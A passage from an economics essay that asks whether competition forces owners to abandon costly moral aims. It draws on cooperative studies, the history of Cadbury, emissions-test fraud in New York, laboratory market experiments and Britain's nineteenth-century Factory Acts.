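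Cooperatives do seem to achieve one of their aims, which is to protect jobs. John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi compared Italian cooperatives with conventional firms in a 2006 article and found that the cooperatives had steadier employment but more variable pay, which was also about 14 per cent lower on average. If a mill with a hundred workers has to cut its wage bill by a tenth, a conventional owner might dismiss ten spinners. A cooperative is more likely to keep all hundred and cut everyone's pay by a tenth, which saves the same amount. It can keep pursuing its aim because the members fund it from their own wages.

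Equal pay is harder to protect. In another study of Uruguay, published in 2016, Burdín found that worker-managed firms paid their members more equally than conventional firms paid their staff, but that the most able members were more likely than others to leave. Here the pressure comes from competition for workers. A cooperative may have to pay its best engineer more to keep her, which makes its pay less equal.

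Cooperatives have no private owner, but they too have to accumulate, because they need to pay for new machines. French law makes them put part of each year's profit into reserves that the members can never divide among themselves. Pérotin regards such reserves as a strength, since they give the firm capital that no departing member can take away.

### Cadbury

Averages like these can't show what happens to an owner's aims over several generations. Cadbury, the English chocolate maker, is a good case because its founding family had strong convictions and controlled the business for well over a century. But choosing a famous firm brings back survivorship bias, since hardly anyone writes the history of Quaker grocers who went bankrupt in the 1860s.

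John Cadbury opened a shop in Birmingham in 1824. He was a Quaker, a member of a Protestant movement that valued plain living, and he sold tea, coffee and drinking chocolate partly as alternatives to alcohol. The business was failing by 1861, when his sons Richard and George took over. Deborah Cadbury, a historian related to the family, describes in *Chocolate Wars* (2010) how each brother invested £4,000 inherited from their mother and lived very frugally while the firm lost money.

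This is when product competition came closest to ending the family's control. The brothers survived as Marx and Weber would expect, by saving and by buying a better machine. The machine, a Dutch press, removed much of the fat from cocoa, so the firm no longer had to mix in starch to soak it up. In 1866 they launched the result as Cocoa Essence and advertised it as pure. Many makers were still adulterating their cocoa, so honesty was a selling point.

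As profits grew, the brothers moved the factory out of the city in 1879, to a site they named Bournville. George later bought land nearby and built houses with gardens, and in 1900 he gave the estate, with about 300 houses, to a charitable trust. He paid for it out of his own fortune, so the gift did not raise the firm's costs, but the firm itself paid for pensions, classes and sports grounds. George's son Edward argued in a 1912 book on the factory that efficiency and the welfare of employees were two sides of the same problem. If he was right, the firm recovered some of this spending through better work.

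It is uncertain how much of this was due to religion. In *The Invention of Corporate Culture* (1993), Michael Rowlinson and John Hassard argued that the firm credited its labour policies to the family's Quaker beliefs mostly in hindsight, in the histories it produced for its 1931 centenary. Other large employers without Quaker owners were introducing similar policies at the time.

The family's principles met a harder test in Africa. In 1901 William Cadbury, Richard's son, learned that labourers were listed among the assets of a plantation for sale on the Portuguese island of São Tomé, where the firm bought much of its cocoa. The firm lobbied the Portuguese government and paid for an investigation, but it went on buying until 1909, by which time it had begun to find cocoa in what is now Ghana. When a newspaper accused it of hypocrisy, Cadbury sued for libel and won, but the jury awarded it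 only a farthing, the smallest coin. The directors said that they would have lost their influence over the Portuguese by leaving sooner. They would also have had to replace much of their cocoa while rivals could still buy from the island. Competition seems to have affected the firm's conduct, though nobody can now separate that motive from the wish to keep its influence.

The family gave up control of the company in stages, each time while the firm was healthy. The firm combined with Fry, another Quaker chocolate maker, in 1919, sold shares to the public in 1962, and merged with the drinks company Schweppes in 1969, partly to become large enough to compete with international food companies. Family members still ran the merged company, and Sir Dominic Cadbury chaired it until 2000. But each generation had divided its shares among more heirs and charitable trusts, and many of them sold. Marx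 had noticed that families break up capital this way. By 2009 the descendants held too few shares to affect a vote.

The later managers answered to other investors. In March 2007 the American investor Nelson Peltz bought about 3 per cent of the shares, and within days the company announced it would separate its drinks business from its confectionery. That year it also promised shareholders higher profit margins and decided to close Fry's old factory at Somerdale, near Bristol, and move production to Poland. Yet some of the older aims survived. In 2009 the managers began making the company's best-known British chocolate bar with Fairtrade cocoa, for which farmers receive a guaranteed minimum price.

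Kraft, an American food company, made its bid for Cadbury public in September 2009. Cadbury's sales were growing and it made about 13 pence of profit on every pound of sales, so its chocolate rivals were not forcing it to sell. Cadbury's board rejected the first offers as too low and in January 2010 accepted one worth about £11.5 billion. Roger Carr, the chairman, said afterwards that hedge funds and other short-term investors had raised their holding from about 5 to 31 per cent of the shares during the bid. They could do so only because longer-term shareholders sold to them at a good price. Kraft had said it would keep the Somerdale factory open, but a week after winning control it said it would go ahead with closing it.

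Dispersed shareholders therefore made the final decision, but only after the family had sold or divided its shares over the previous fifty years. Competition in selling chocolate played a smaller part, mainly by making a merger with Schweppes attractive. Even if the company had stayed in the family, the heirs might not have shared George Cadbury's aims. He gave the houses at Bournville to a trust, which still runs them, but left his share of the company to his family.

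## Does competition change how people behave?

Competition may have been one reason Cadbury took so long to stop buying cocoa from São Tomé. If so, it influenced the owners' conduct without removing them or, as far as anyone can tell, changing their convictions. Economists have looked for this kind of pressure both in actual trades and in the laboratory. Formation, in which life in the market changes what people want, is much harder to observe.

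### Why an owner might stop paying for her principles

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition can lead firms to employ children or pay bribes even when their owners care about behaving well, though people usually blame greed. He assumes that owners treat good conduct like other things they pay for, and buy less of it when their income falls.

Suppose the mill owner refuses to employ children. She mak£1,000 a year and could make £1,200 with them. Then her rivals hire children, the price of yarn falls, and she makes only £300 a year, or £500 if she hires children too. Refusing still costs her £200 a year, but that is now two-fifths of what she could make, up from a sixth. She may give in, although her values have not changed and she is not yet losing money. If the price falls further, she will have to hire children or close.

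On this account, competition spreads misconduct that cuts costs. An importer who owes £100 in duty and pays an official £30 to overlook it saves £70, and can undersell an honest rival. If the official instead demands £30 on top of the duty, the importer's costs rise and he has a reason to complain to the police. Shleifer expects competition between firms to spread only the first kind of bribe. The second kind can still spread where officials have to buy their posts, because honest officials can't afford to.

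Shleifer thinks protests can persuade a company like Nike, whose brand earns it extra profit, but will rarely persuade firms with no profit to spare. He still expects competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it drives innovation and growth, and people in richer societies will pay more for good conduct, both privately and through governments that enforce the law. He also cites the economist Benjamin Friedman, who argues that people's moral views become more inclusive as societies grow richer, which would be a case of formation.

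Shleifer gives no figures for either long-run effect, and growth may help the mill owner less than he suggests. Her country could become ten times richer while competition kept her profit low. Refusing to hire children would then be as hard for her as before, unless customers paid extra for goods made without child labor or a law stopped her rivals from hiring children.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the view that competition generally lowers standards. In their theory, more intense competition does not change the behaviour of profitable suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions, but it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and of non-profits. An owner who gives up much profit to keep the working day to ten hours seems closer to the highly ethical suppliers.

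### Emissions tests in New York

In New York State, licensed private garages test cars' emissions. Garages could attract customers by passing cars that should fail, but not by charging less, because the state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer might spend over $2,000 a year on servicing and repairs.

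Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and compared pass rates after adjusting for neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so for each additional rival, garages let through a little over one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had the largest effect, about three times the average.

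Garages might cluster where people look after their cars, so Bennett and colleagues also checked for more direct signs of cheating. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but some of its indicators then stay unset until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on later cars, so older cars were easier to pass this way. Each extra rival raised the older cars' pass rate by about a quarter of a percentage point and had almost no effect on the newer cars' rate.

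Rivals did not raise pass rates at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. They also did not affect pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New garages, most of which closed within two years, responded to nearby rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones.

This is good evidence that competition changes conduct, though each rival has a small effect. Earlier studies of an older kind of test estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. If cheating was anywhere near as common under the new test, most of it must have had causes other than an extra rival nearby. We can also infer little from the figures about the garage owners' values, because an honest owner who cheats reluctantly and an unscrupulous one who cheats whenever it is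 profitable would both favour the customers most likely to leave.

Studies of other kinds of misconduct have had conflicting results. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research in which carmakers facing fiercer competition cheated more on emissions. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* reports that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Both results could be right, since faking a test result can win customers, while an injured worker can cost an employer money.

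### Ten euros or a mouse

Researchers can decide who trades in a laboratory, but they can't randomly assign rivals to garages. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) had people choose between receiving money and saving a mouse's life. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have died. The experimenters bought and looked after the ones participants saved.

In an experiment, 46 per cent of people who decided alone let a mouse die for ten euros. Others bargained in pairs, as a buyer and a seller, over how to split 20 euros that they would receive only if they let a mouse die, and 72 per cent of the sellers were willing to accept ten euros or less. In a larger market of seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76 per cent, and sellers asked for only about five euros, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013), a post on an environmental law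 blog.

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. An announcement of the results, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), described people as ignoring their own moral standards when they act in markets. If that description is right, people keep their standards, and the experiment measured pressure on how they act.

But a seller who faced a single buyer had no rival to undersell her, so the comparison between individuals and pairs doesn't test competition in Marx's sense. The larger market does, and the share of sellers willing to let a mouse die was hardly higher there than in the pairs. Competition seems mainly to have lowered the price sellers asked.

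Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, object that most shoppers never bargain. Shoppers see a price and take it or leave it, as the people who decided alone did, so Breyer and Weimann think the solitary choice was the real market. They also point out that about the same share of mice died either way, 45.9 per cent when people decided alone and 47.7 per cent when they bargained in pairs.

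Falk and Szech replied that there is a difference despite this similarity. If 45.9 per cent of people would accept ten euros and both members of a pair had to agree, we would expect only about 21 per cent of the mice to die. Breyer and Weimann answered that 21 per cent is too low, because a person who would settle for four euros can make a deal with one who wants fifteen. They are right, but they don't work out the correct figure.

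Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found a more serious problem with Falk and Szech's comparison. People who decided alone had chosen once, whereas the pairs had bargained ten times, and Falk and Szech had counted the lowest price each seller would accept in any round. Bartling and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Zurich with and without a market, each for one round and for ten. Instead of saving a mouse, participants could give up as much as 20 Swiss francs so that the experimenters would donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table gives the share who would take ten francs or less and let the patient lose the donation.

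| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

When Bartling and colleagues compared one round without a market to ten rounds with one, they reproduced the original result. But when the number of rounds was the same, the market made no statistically significant difference. Part of the effect of repetition comes from the method of counting, since ten rounds give a person ten chances to lower her price. When they used each person's median price instead, the ten-round figures fell to about 57 per cent both with and without a market, still well above the figures for a single round.

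Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who behave well in one round may feel entitled to behave worse in another. About 40 per cent of those who made ten decisions without a market never changed their price, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who decided once. Repetition matters outside the laboratory too, because every week an owner who wants to keep the ten-hour day has to resist the temptation to lengthen it. But she would face that temptation even without rivals.

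People may also act worse when they think their own choice makes no difference. *Diffusion of being pivotal and immoral outcomes* (2020) tested this in group decisions, again including some about mice, and found that participants' beliefs about whether their choice mattered largely explained the results. The effect grew when participants repeated the experiment. An employer who expects another firm to hire the children anyway has a similar excuse, although competition may mean that the other firm really would hire them.

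### Forty-five experiments on the same question

The results from Bonn and Zurich might depend on how the researchers set up each experiment. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore asked teams of researchers to design experiments to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of these online, randomly assigning 18,123 participants to them.

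In one experiment, participants earned ten pence for each puzzle they reported solving, and they could exaggerate. Those in the competition group got another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. In another experiment, some participants first competed for a £10 prize by positioning sliders on a screen, and then everyone decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

Overall, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The average effect was about −0.086 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ. The average person in the competition groups behaved about as morally as someone at the 47th percentile without competition. With the same method of analysis applied to all the experiments, seven showed at least suggestive evidence of harm and two of improvement, while the other 36 showed no clear effect.

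The results also varied far more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three out of ten designs. A single experiment of the usual size could plausibly produce an estimate anywhere from −0.48 to 0.31. Even with unlimited participants, the range would be −0.42 to 0.25, because the differences between designs would remain. Falk and Szech's experiment and the one in Zurich each used a single design, so both are subject to this uncertainty.

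If Shleifer is right, competition should do the most harm where bad behaviour helps people win, as in the puzzle experiment. Bad behaviour helped people win in 26 of the designs and made no difference to who won in the other 19. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups of designs. That counts somewhat against Shleifer, but they had too few designs to detect a modest difference. The participants were also strangers competing online for small sums, and none of them stood to lose a business.

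### What people take home from the market

Legal Planet objected to Falk and Szech's word "erode" because it implies a lasting change, which their experiments could not establish. Sessions in the Zurich experiment lasted between an hour and an hour and a half, so people had time to act against their standards for money but hardly enough time to acquire new ones. The slider experiment comes a little closer to measuring whether people form new standards, because it tests whether competition affects a later decision unrelated to winning, but people make that decision only minutes after competing.

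Chen and Reinhart, in *Markets and Morality*, randomly assigned workers in several countries to different pay schemes and studied their moral views and donations. In poorer countries, workers paid by tournament became more committed to the idea that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The more productive workers also gave more to charity, while the less productive gave less. In richer countries, the effect on moral views reversed, and the effect on donations was not statistically significant. These changes may not last, and their direction varied with the country's wealth and the worker's productivity.

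Evidence on longer exposure comes mostly from comparing societies. For *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich and colleagues (2010) ran experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage workers in Missouri. They measured involvement in markets by the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. In the simplest experiment, one person received a day's local wage and decided how much of it to give an anonymous partner, who could not refuse or retaliate.

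People in societies more involved in markets gave more. Average gifts ranged from 26 to 47 per cent of the money, and their correlation with a population's involvement in markets was 0.72. Across this and two related experiments, offers were about 2 to 3.4 points higher when people bought 20 percentage points more of their food, after allowing for income, wealth, education and other differences. Because the partner in the simplest experiment could not punish a small gift, Henrich and colleagues think people had probably internalised a norm of fairness towards strangers. The pattern has exceptions, such as the Au of New Guinea, who buy almost none of their food but make fairly generous offers.

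The correlation could also arise because fair-minded people move closer to markets. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, a research review, cites a study that suggests migration doesn't explain the correlation. The study covered 57 Ethiopian communities where customary rights tie people to their land. Markets may still spread more easily where people already trust strangers, which would produce the same correlation.

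Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups that used money and traded with other communities had more stories about trust, helping others and moral rules that apply to everyone. To test whether trade was a cause, Enke compared groups whose exposure to trade differed because of how close they lived to historical trade routes or how varied their local environment was. He found a similar pattern, but calls this evidence tentative.

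People who take part in markets may be fairer to strangers but less loyal to neighbours. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) quotes a study of 543 people in 13 Greenland villages, in which participants had a chance to break rules. Those who took part in markets behaved better towards anonymous people than other villagers did, and applied the same standards to strangers and people from their own village. The other villagers treated people from their own village better than strangers. Comparing people within the same village rules out many differences between places, but the researchers did not decide who entered the market, so market participation may not have caused the difference in behaviour.

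These findings count against a general claim that markets make people selfish. But buying food and trading with strangers are much milder experiences than running a mill while rivals cut their prices, and a gift to an anonymous partner involves no competitor. Weber also claimed that capitalism "educates" people to treat making money as an end in itself, which is different from making them selfish. Someone could share half a day's wage with a stranger and still feel unable to stop expanding her business, and none of these studies asked participants about that.

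## When can owners escape the pressure?

An owner who still wants a shorter working day after years of competition needs some way to grant it and stay in business. In 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law. They deplored the state of child labour in their trade but said they could not end it by "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". Marx cites the petition in a footnote to his statement that overwork does not depend on an individual owner's good or ill will.

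In a later edition he added a case from Blackburn, Lancashire. Cotton had become expensive, and the town's manufacturers agreed to run their mills for shorter hours for a fixed period, which ended in about November 1871. The wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, took advantage of the fall in output to expand, and made large profits at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day, and promised money for the campaign.

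The Blackburn manufacturers agreed to shorter hours to cope with the price of cotton, not to spare their workers. Marx doesn't say that the wealthier firms broke the agreement. They may have kept to it and installed more looms, which a nine-hour law would not have prevented.

### Why each firm defects

Suppose two potteries sell the same plates. If both work children long hours, each makes £500 a year. If both cut the hours, each makes £450. If only one cuts the hours, it makes £200 and the other makes £700, because the other can charge less and take its customers. Suppose each owner would give up £100 a year to spare the children in her own pottery. The table adds £100 to an owner's profit whenever she cuts the hours, and lists her figure before her rival's.

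| | Rival cuts hours | Rival keeps long hours |
|---|---|---|
| She cuts hours | £550, £550 | £300, £700 |
| She keeps long hours | £700, £300 | £500, £500 |

If her rival cuts his hours, she gets £700 by keeping hers long and £550 by cutting them. If he keeps his long, she gets £500 by doing the same and £300 by cutting hers. The same is true for him, so both keep long hours and get £500 each, although they would get £550 each if both cut their hours. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise to cut hours doesn't help, because each owner still gains by breaking it.

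John Stuart Mill described the problem in 1832 while discussing child labour. He wrote that a rule may benefit everybody if everybody follows it, yet no individual has an interest in following it "unless he has some assurance that others will do so too" (quoted in Ertürk 2019, *Class Agency under Conditions of Self-Enforcement*).

An owner who cares enough about the children can ignore the dilemma. If she would give up more than £300 a year for them, she will cut the hours whatever her rival does, even if that leaves her with £200.

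Two owners who compete every year might also make an agreement hold. Suppose each threatens to go back to long hours for good if the other cheats. A cheat then gains £150 in the first year and loses £50 in every later year, so an owner who values a pound next year at 75p or more today will keep the agreement. That doesn't take much patience. The potters had more reason to be pessimistic because there were 26 of them, besides any firms that had not signed. None could easily watch the hours in all the others' workshops, and going back to long hours would have punished the honest firms along with the cheat.

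A law that fines owners for keeping long hours can change the figures. If an owner can expect to pay more than £200 a year for keeping long hours, she does better to cut hours whatever her rival does. If she can expect to pay between £150 and £200, she does better to cut hours only if he does too. Ertürk extends this reasoning to a whole trade. Once enough firms obey the law, the others gain by obeying it too. The weaker the penalty, the more firms have to obey before this happens.

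The potters' petition suggests that some owners would welcome such a law. But each owner does best, with £700, under a law that binds everyone except her.

### The Factory Acts

Parliament passed five laws on factory labour between 1802 and 1833 but, according to Marx, voted no money to enforce them. An old essay, *Factory Act Legislation*, explains that local justices were supposed to appoint visitors to inspect the mills but neglected to.

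The Factory Act of 1833 was the first with any force. In most textile mills, it banned work by children under nine and limited older children to eight hours a day and young people between 13 and 18 to twelve. It also created a national inspectorate, although according to the UK Parliament website this had four men for 4,000 mills.

Fines were low. A list of prosecutions reproduced by The National Archives includes William Kirk, a Burnley employer who was fined £3, plus £1 in costs, for employing two young people without the required medical certificates. Marx reports that in 1836 some Quaker mill owners in Yorkshire were charged with keeping five boys at work from six on Friday morning until four on Saturday afternoon, with breaks only for meals and an hour's sleep. They paid a fine of £20.

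Some owners told the inspectors how much they could gain by cheating. One "highly respectable master" said that ten extra minutes a day would be worth £1,000 a year to him. If he was right, he could have paid fifty £20 fines a year before losing money. Few mills were probably large enough for ten minutes to be worth so much, but the inspectors reported that many owners weighed the small fines against the profit and took the risk.

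The act also let owners start and stop each young worker's hours at any time between 5:30 a.m. and 8:30 p.m. Owners moved workers in and out of the mill in relays, so an inspector who found a boy at a machine at 7 p.m. couldn't tell whether he had started at 7 a.m. or at noon.

A law like this can leave a scrupulous owner worse off than she would be without it. Before the law, she and her rival would both have kept long hours and made £500 each. If she now obeys and he doesn't, she gets £300 and he gets £700. This explains why law-abiding manufacturers petitioned Parliament about their competitors. Some of those competitors were better placed to cheat because they were in large towns, where they could find enough workers to run relays, which owners in the country often could not.

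Parliament tightened the rules in 1844. It limited women to twelve hours a day as well, and required owners to count every young worker's day from when the first of them started, by a public clock. Marx says that because most mills couldn't run without women and young people, the twelve-hour day became general for men too in the industries under the act.

In 1847 Parliament went further and passed the Ten Hours' Act, which took full effect in May 1848. Many owners responded by bringing back the relays. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, and the magistrates supported him in only one case. Many magistrates were mill owners themselves. In Stockport, an inspector refused a cotton spinner called Eskrigge permission to run relays. A few months later Eskrigge presided over the trial of another spinner, apparently a relation, who had introduced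 the same scheme. Three of the four magistrates were cotton spinners. The court acquitted the man, and Eskrigge then introduced the scheme in his own mill.

In February 1850 one of the highest courts in England ruled that the wording of the 1844 act did not forbid relays. Workers held angry meetings across Lancashire and Yorkshire. Some owners were unhappy too, because the rules now differed between the two counties and could differ even between neighbouring parishes. Parliament passed a compromise that August. Women and young people would work ten and a half hours on weekdays and seven and a half on Saturdays, all between fixed times, which ended the relays. A further act in 1853 stopped owners from using children to keep the men at work into the evening.

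Ertürk thinks workers did some of the enforcing that the state could not. If an owner who broke the law had to expect trouble from an organised workforce as well as a small fine, obeying became the better choice for more firms. This fits the timing, and Marx says the men's resistance defeated the plan to lengthen their day by using children. But Ertürk's model shows only how the acts could have become self-enforcing. He has no figures on how often workers punished owners for cheating, or how much it cost the owners.

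Workers also paid for part of the shorter day. Horner met men whose wages had fallen from ten shillings a week to seven and sixpence, partly because of a general pay cut and partly because they worked fewer hours.

The industry survived shorter hours without relays, though the owners had warned that it could not. Marx calls the growth of the regulated industries between 1853 and 1860 wonderful, and says that owners who had fought the law for decades now boasted of how well they compared with unregulated trades. Cotton was so prosperous around 1860 that a deputation went to London to ask for workhouse children for the Lancashire mills.

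This shows that the industry could withstand the law, but not that the law helped it. Britain had also abolished its duties on imported grain and raw cotton in the 1840s, and the industry might have grown even faster with a longer working day. Either way, a mill owner in the 1850s could run a ten-and-a-half-hour day without losing her customers to a nearby mill.

### Did the large mills want the law?

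The table of payoffs assumes that owners prefer shorter hours for everyone because they care about the children. Owners who care only about money could have the same preference. If every pottery cuts its hours, the trade makes fewer plates and the price goes up, so each owner might make £550 when all work short hours and £500 when all work long ones. The payoffs would be the same as in the table, but the law would be helping owners to act as a *cartel*, a group of firms that restrict output to raise prices.

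The economist Howard Marvel read the 1833 act in roughly this way in *Factory Regulation* (1977). According to *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020), a blog post by Jane Takes on History about his argument, Marvel thought the largest textile manufacturers wanted the act because it would hurt their smaller competitors. Large mills mostly ran on steam, while many small ones ran on water and worked long hours to make up the time they lost when the river flooded or ran low. Small mills also employed more children. The Reform Act of 1832 had brought large manufacturers into Parliament, which a year later passed a factory law that cost them less than it cost their rivals.

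Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, estimates from inspectors' reports that the share of children in the workforce was 50 to 200 per cent higher in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones. At the low end, children made up about 14 per cent of workers in steam mills and 21 per cent in water mills. Suppose the law adds £2 a year to the cost of each child's work. A steam mill with a hundred workers then pays £28 more, and a water mill of the same size pays £42 more. If the price of yarn then rises enough to bring each mill another £35, the steam mill gains £7 from the law and the water mill loses £7.

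Marvel also found that small mills received a disproportionate share of the penalties. As Jane Takes on History points out, he wasn't sure whether this was because the large mills had political influence or because the small ones broke the law more often. Small mills had more reason to break the law, so the second explanation doesn't require the large mills to have schemed against them.

*Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act* (Özgür, 2012) describes two other views of who backed the Act. The economist Nassau Senior wrote in 1837 that adult spinners had campaigned about child labour to shorten their own day and raise the price of their labour. Karl Polanyi, a twentieth-century historian of markets, thought landlords had resisted the mill owners, whose demand for cheap food threatened the landlords' rents.

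Some of the evidence fits Marvel poorly. Andrew Ure, whose 1835 guide to the factories supported the industrialists in almost everything, was extremely hostile to the act and blamed the spinners' union for it. Marx says that manufacturers agitated against the act for years and frightened the government in 1835 into proposing that childhood should end at 12 instead of 13. Marvel could reply that these were the manufacturers who stood to lose. Toms and Shepherd's *Accounting and social conflict* (2017) does find that cotton masters divided over regulation according to their technology and costs. The reformers among them used their own business accounts to answer claims that shorter hours would destroy profits. But Toms and Shepherd see these owners as allies of a workers' movement, not as the people who created the law.

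The large mills may also have needed little help. According to the history *The Industrial Revolution*, by 1833 competition was already eliminating the small mills and water mills, which treated children worst. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* (Galbi, 1994) finds that the share of children in cotton factories had fallen significantly before the act, as more adults with factory experience became available. Historians still disagree about this trend. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) cites research on working-class autobiographies which suggests that child labour intensified during the central period of industrialisation.

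Ertürk objects that Marvel's reading overlooks the owners' shared problem. Every mill needed healthy workers in the long run, but none could gain by protecting them if the others did not. In *The political economy of state regulation*, Moos (2021) similarly argues that the acts dealt with overexploitation caused by the incentives of firms and households.

These explanations can all be partly right, since people who want different things from a bill can all vote for it. Marvel's argument seems most useful as a warning that the law is more likely to protect a costly aim if it costs the most influential firms less than it costs their rivals. Some people now suspect this motive when AI companies call for regulation. The silk manufacturers were the opposite case. Silk employed the largest share of children of any textile trade, and its owners told Parliament that the 1833 act would stop their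 works. They won an exemption from most of its rules on child labour.

A mill owner who relied on water power might have wanted to spare the children as much as anyone. But a law protecting them could have put her out of business, even while it let a steam-powered rival follow his conscience and stay profitable.

### The quiet life

An owner with no close rivals can shorten the working day without a law, as the monopolist in Marx's example of the twelve articles could. In 1935 the economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life", meaning that a monopolist may prefer comfort to earning every possible pound.

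In a large company, however, the shareholders rarely run the business. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) note that 90 per cent of chief executives in a sample of large American companies owned less than 5 per cent of the shares. If such a manager lets profits fall, the other shareholders bear nearly all the loss. But a low share price may attract a *hostile takeover*, in which a buyer acquires the company against the managers' wishes and usually replaces them.

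Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. A buyer who acquired a large block of shares without the board's consent had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets, and many buyers relied on such sales to pay for their takeovers. Bertrand and Mullainathan used these laws to study how managers behave when the threat of a takeover is weaker.

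Each state's law applied to companies legally registered there, wherever their factories were. Suppose two factories stand in New York, one owned by a company registered in Delaware and the other by a company registered in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first company's managers gained protection, but both factories faced the same local economy. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared the changes in many such factories.

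In the protected factories, production workers' wages rose by about 1 per cent and white-collar wages by about 4 per cent. The companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, so they stayed about the same size overall. Productivity and the return on capital both fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that managers wanted to avoid difficult decisions and friction with their staff.

This bears on whether growth becomes an aim in its own right. If years of competition had given these managers a passion for expansion, they should have expanded faster once nobody could punish them for it. On average they didn't, although economists had often assumed that managers would build empires if shareholders let them. Their spending on new capital stayed about the same, so they hadn't stopped accumulating either.

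The managers, not the owners, used the slack. A shareholder who wanted to fund a hospital had less money to do it. The workers gained something, but unequally. In a factory with a hundred production workers on $30,000 and thirty office staff on $50,000, the pay rises would total $30,000 for the production workers and $60,000 for the office staff. Fewer than a quarter of the employees would get two-thirds of the money. The protected American banks had similarly favoured some of their staff over others.

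Managers had often asked for the protection themselves. Bertrand and Mullainathan report that a single company that felt threatened typically lobbied for the law, which legislators sometimes passed in an emergency session. People called Arizona's law the "Greyhound Bill" because executives of the Greyhound bus company had practically written it. This casts some doubt on the results, since companies in trouble might have had lower profits even without the law. But few companies lobbied, and the laws covered every company registered in the state.

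Laws that protect a company from takeover don't protect it from rivals. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, compared the effects of such laws across industries. After the laws passed, companies in industries with little competition became significantly less profitable, and their wages, overheads and other costs rose. Companies in competitive industries showed no significant change. Their managers had less to fear from shareholders, but rivals could still undersell them.

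A patient investor, or a foundation that will never sell, may therefore not be enough to protect a costly aim. Even if the mill owner's shareholders all favour the ten-hour day, she still has to sell yarn at the going price. And if she has many shareholders and no rivals, one of the shareholders may sell to somebody who will lengthen the day again.

### Foreign rivals, investors and newcomers

A law on hours can't bind a mill in another country. Lord Althorp, who led for the government in the House of Commons, objected to the original, stricter bill in 1833 because he feared it would help foreign competitors. *The Industrial Revolution* takes his fear seriously, because the United States and France together already made two-thirds as much cotton as Britain. In the table, the English owner gets £300 if a foreign pottery keeps long hours, and her own country's law now forbids her to do the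 same.

The British cotton industry could bear the cost of shorter hours. An inspector reported in 1855 that people in Prussian factories worked at least ten hours a week longer than those in English ones, yet the English industry kept growing. Better machinery or more experienced workers could explain this. If an English spinner produces two pounds of yarn an hour, she makes 120 pounds in a sixty-hour week, while a Prussian who produces a pound and a half an hour makes only 105 pounds in seventy hours. Lower Prussian wages narrowed the English advantage. Still, as long as an industry keeps a lead like this, it can survive a limit on hours that would ruin a weaker one.

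Other countries could pass similar laws. After its 1848 revolution, France limited the working day to twelve hours in all workshops. The Belgian government told a British diplomat in 1862 that for three years it had wanted to regulate child labour, but had met jealous opposition every time. In 1866 a congress of the International Working Men's Association, to which Marx belonged, proposed eight hours as the legal limit. Countries that try to agree on such a limit face the same problem as the potters, but have no parliament above them to petition.

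Investors limit the freedom that comes from market power, even without meaning to interfere. Suppose the mill owner has a secure monopoly that earns £2,000 a year on a mill that cost £10,000, when other businesses earn 10 per cent. She needs only £1,000 to do as well as other owners and can spend the rest on her spinners. If she sells, buyers will pay up to £20,000, the price at which £2,000 is an ordinary return. A new owner who pays that much has the same monopoly but nothing to spare. If he shortens the day, he earns less than he could have earned elsewhere, and if he borrowed to buy the mill, he may not be able to pay the interest. The extra profit therefore benefits the person who built or inherited the monopoly, who can spend it on her workers or take its value in cash by selling.

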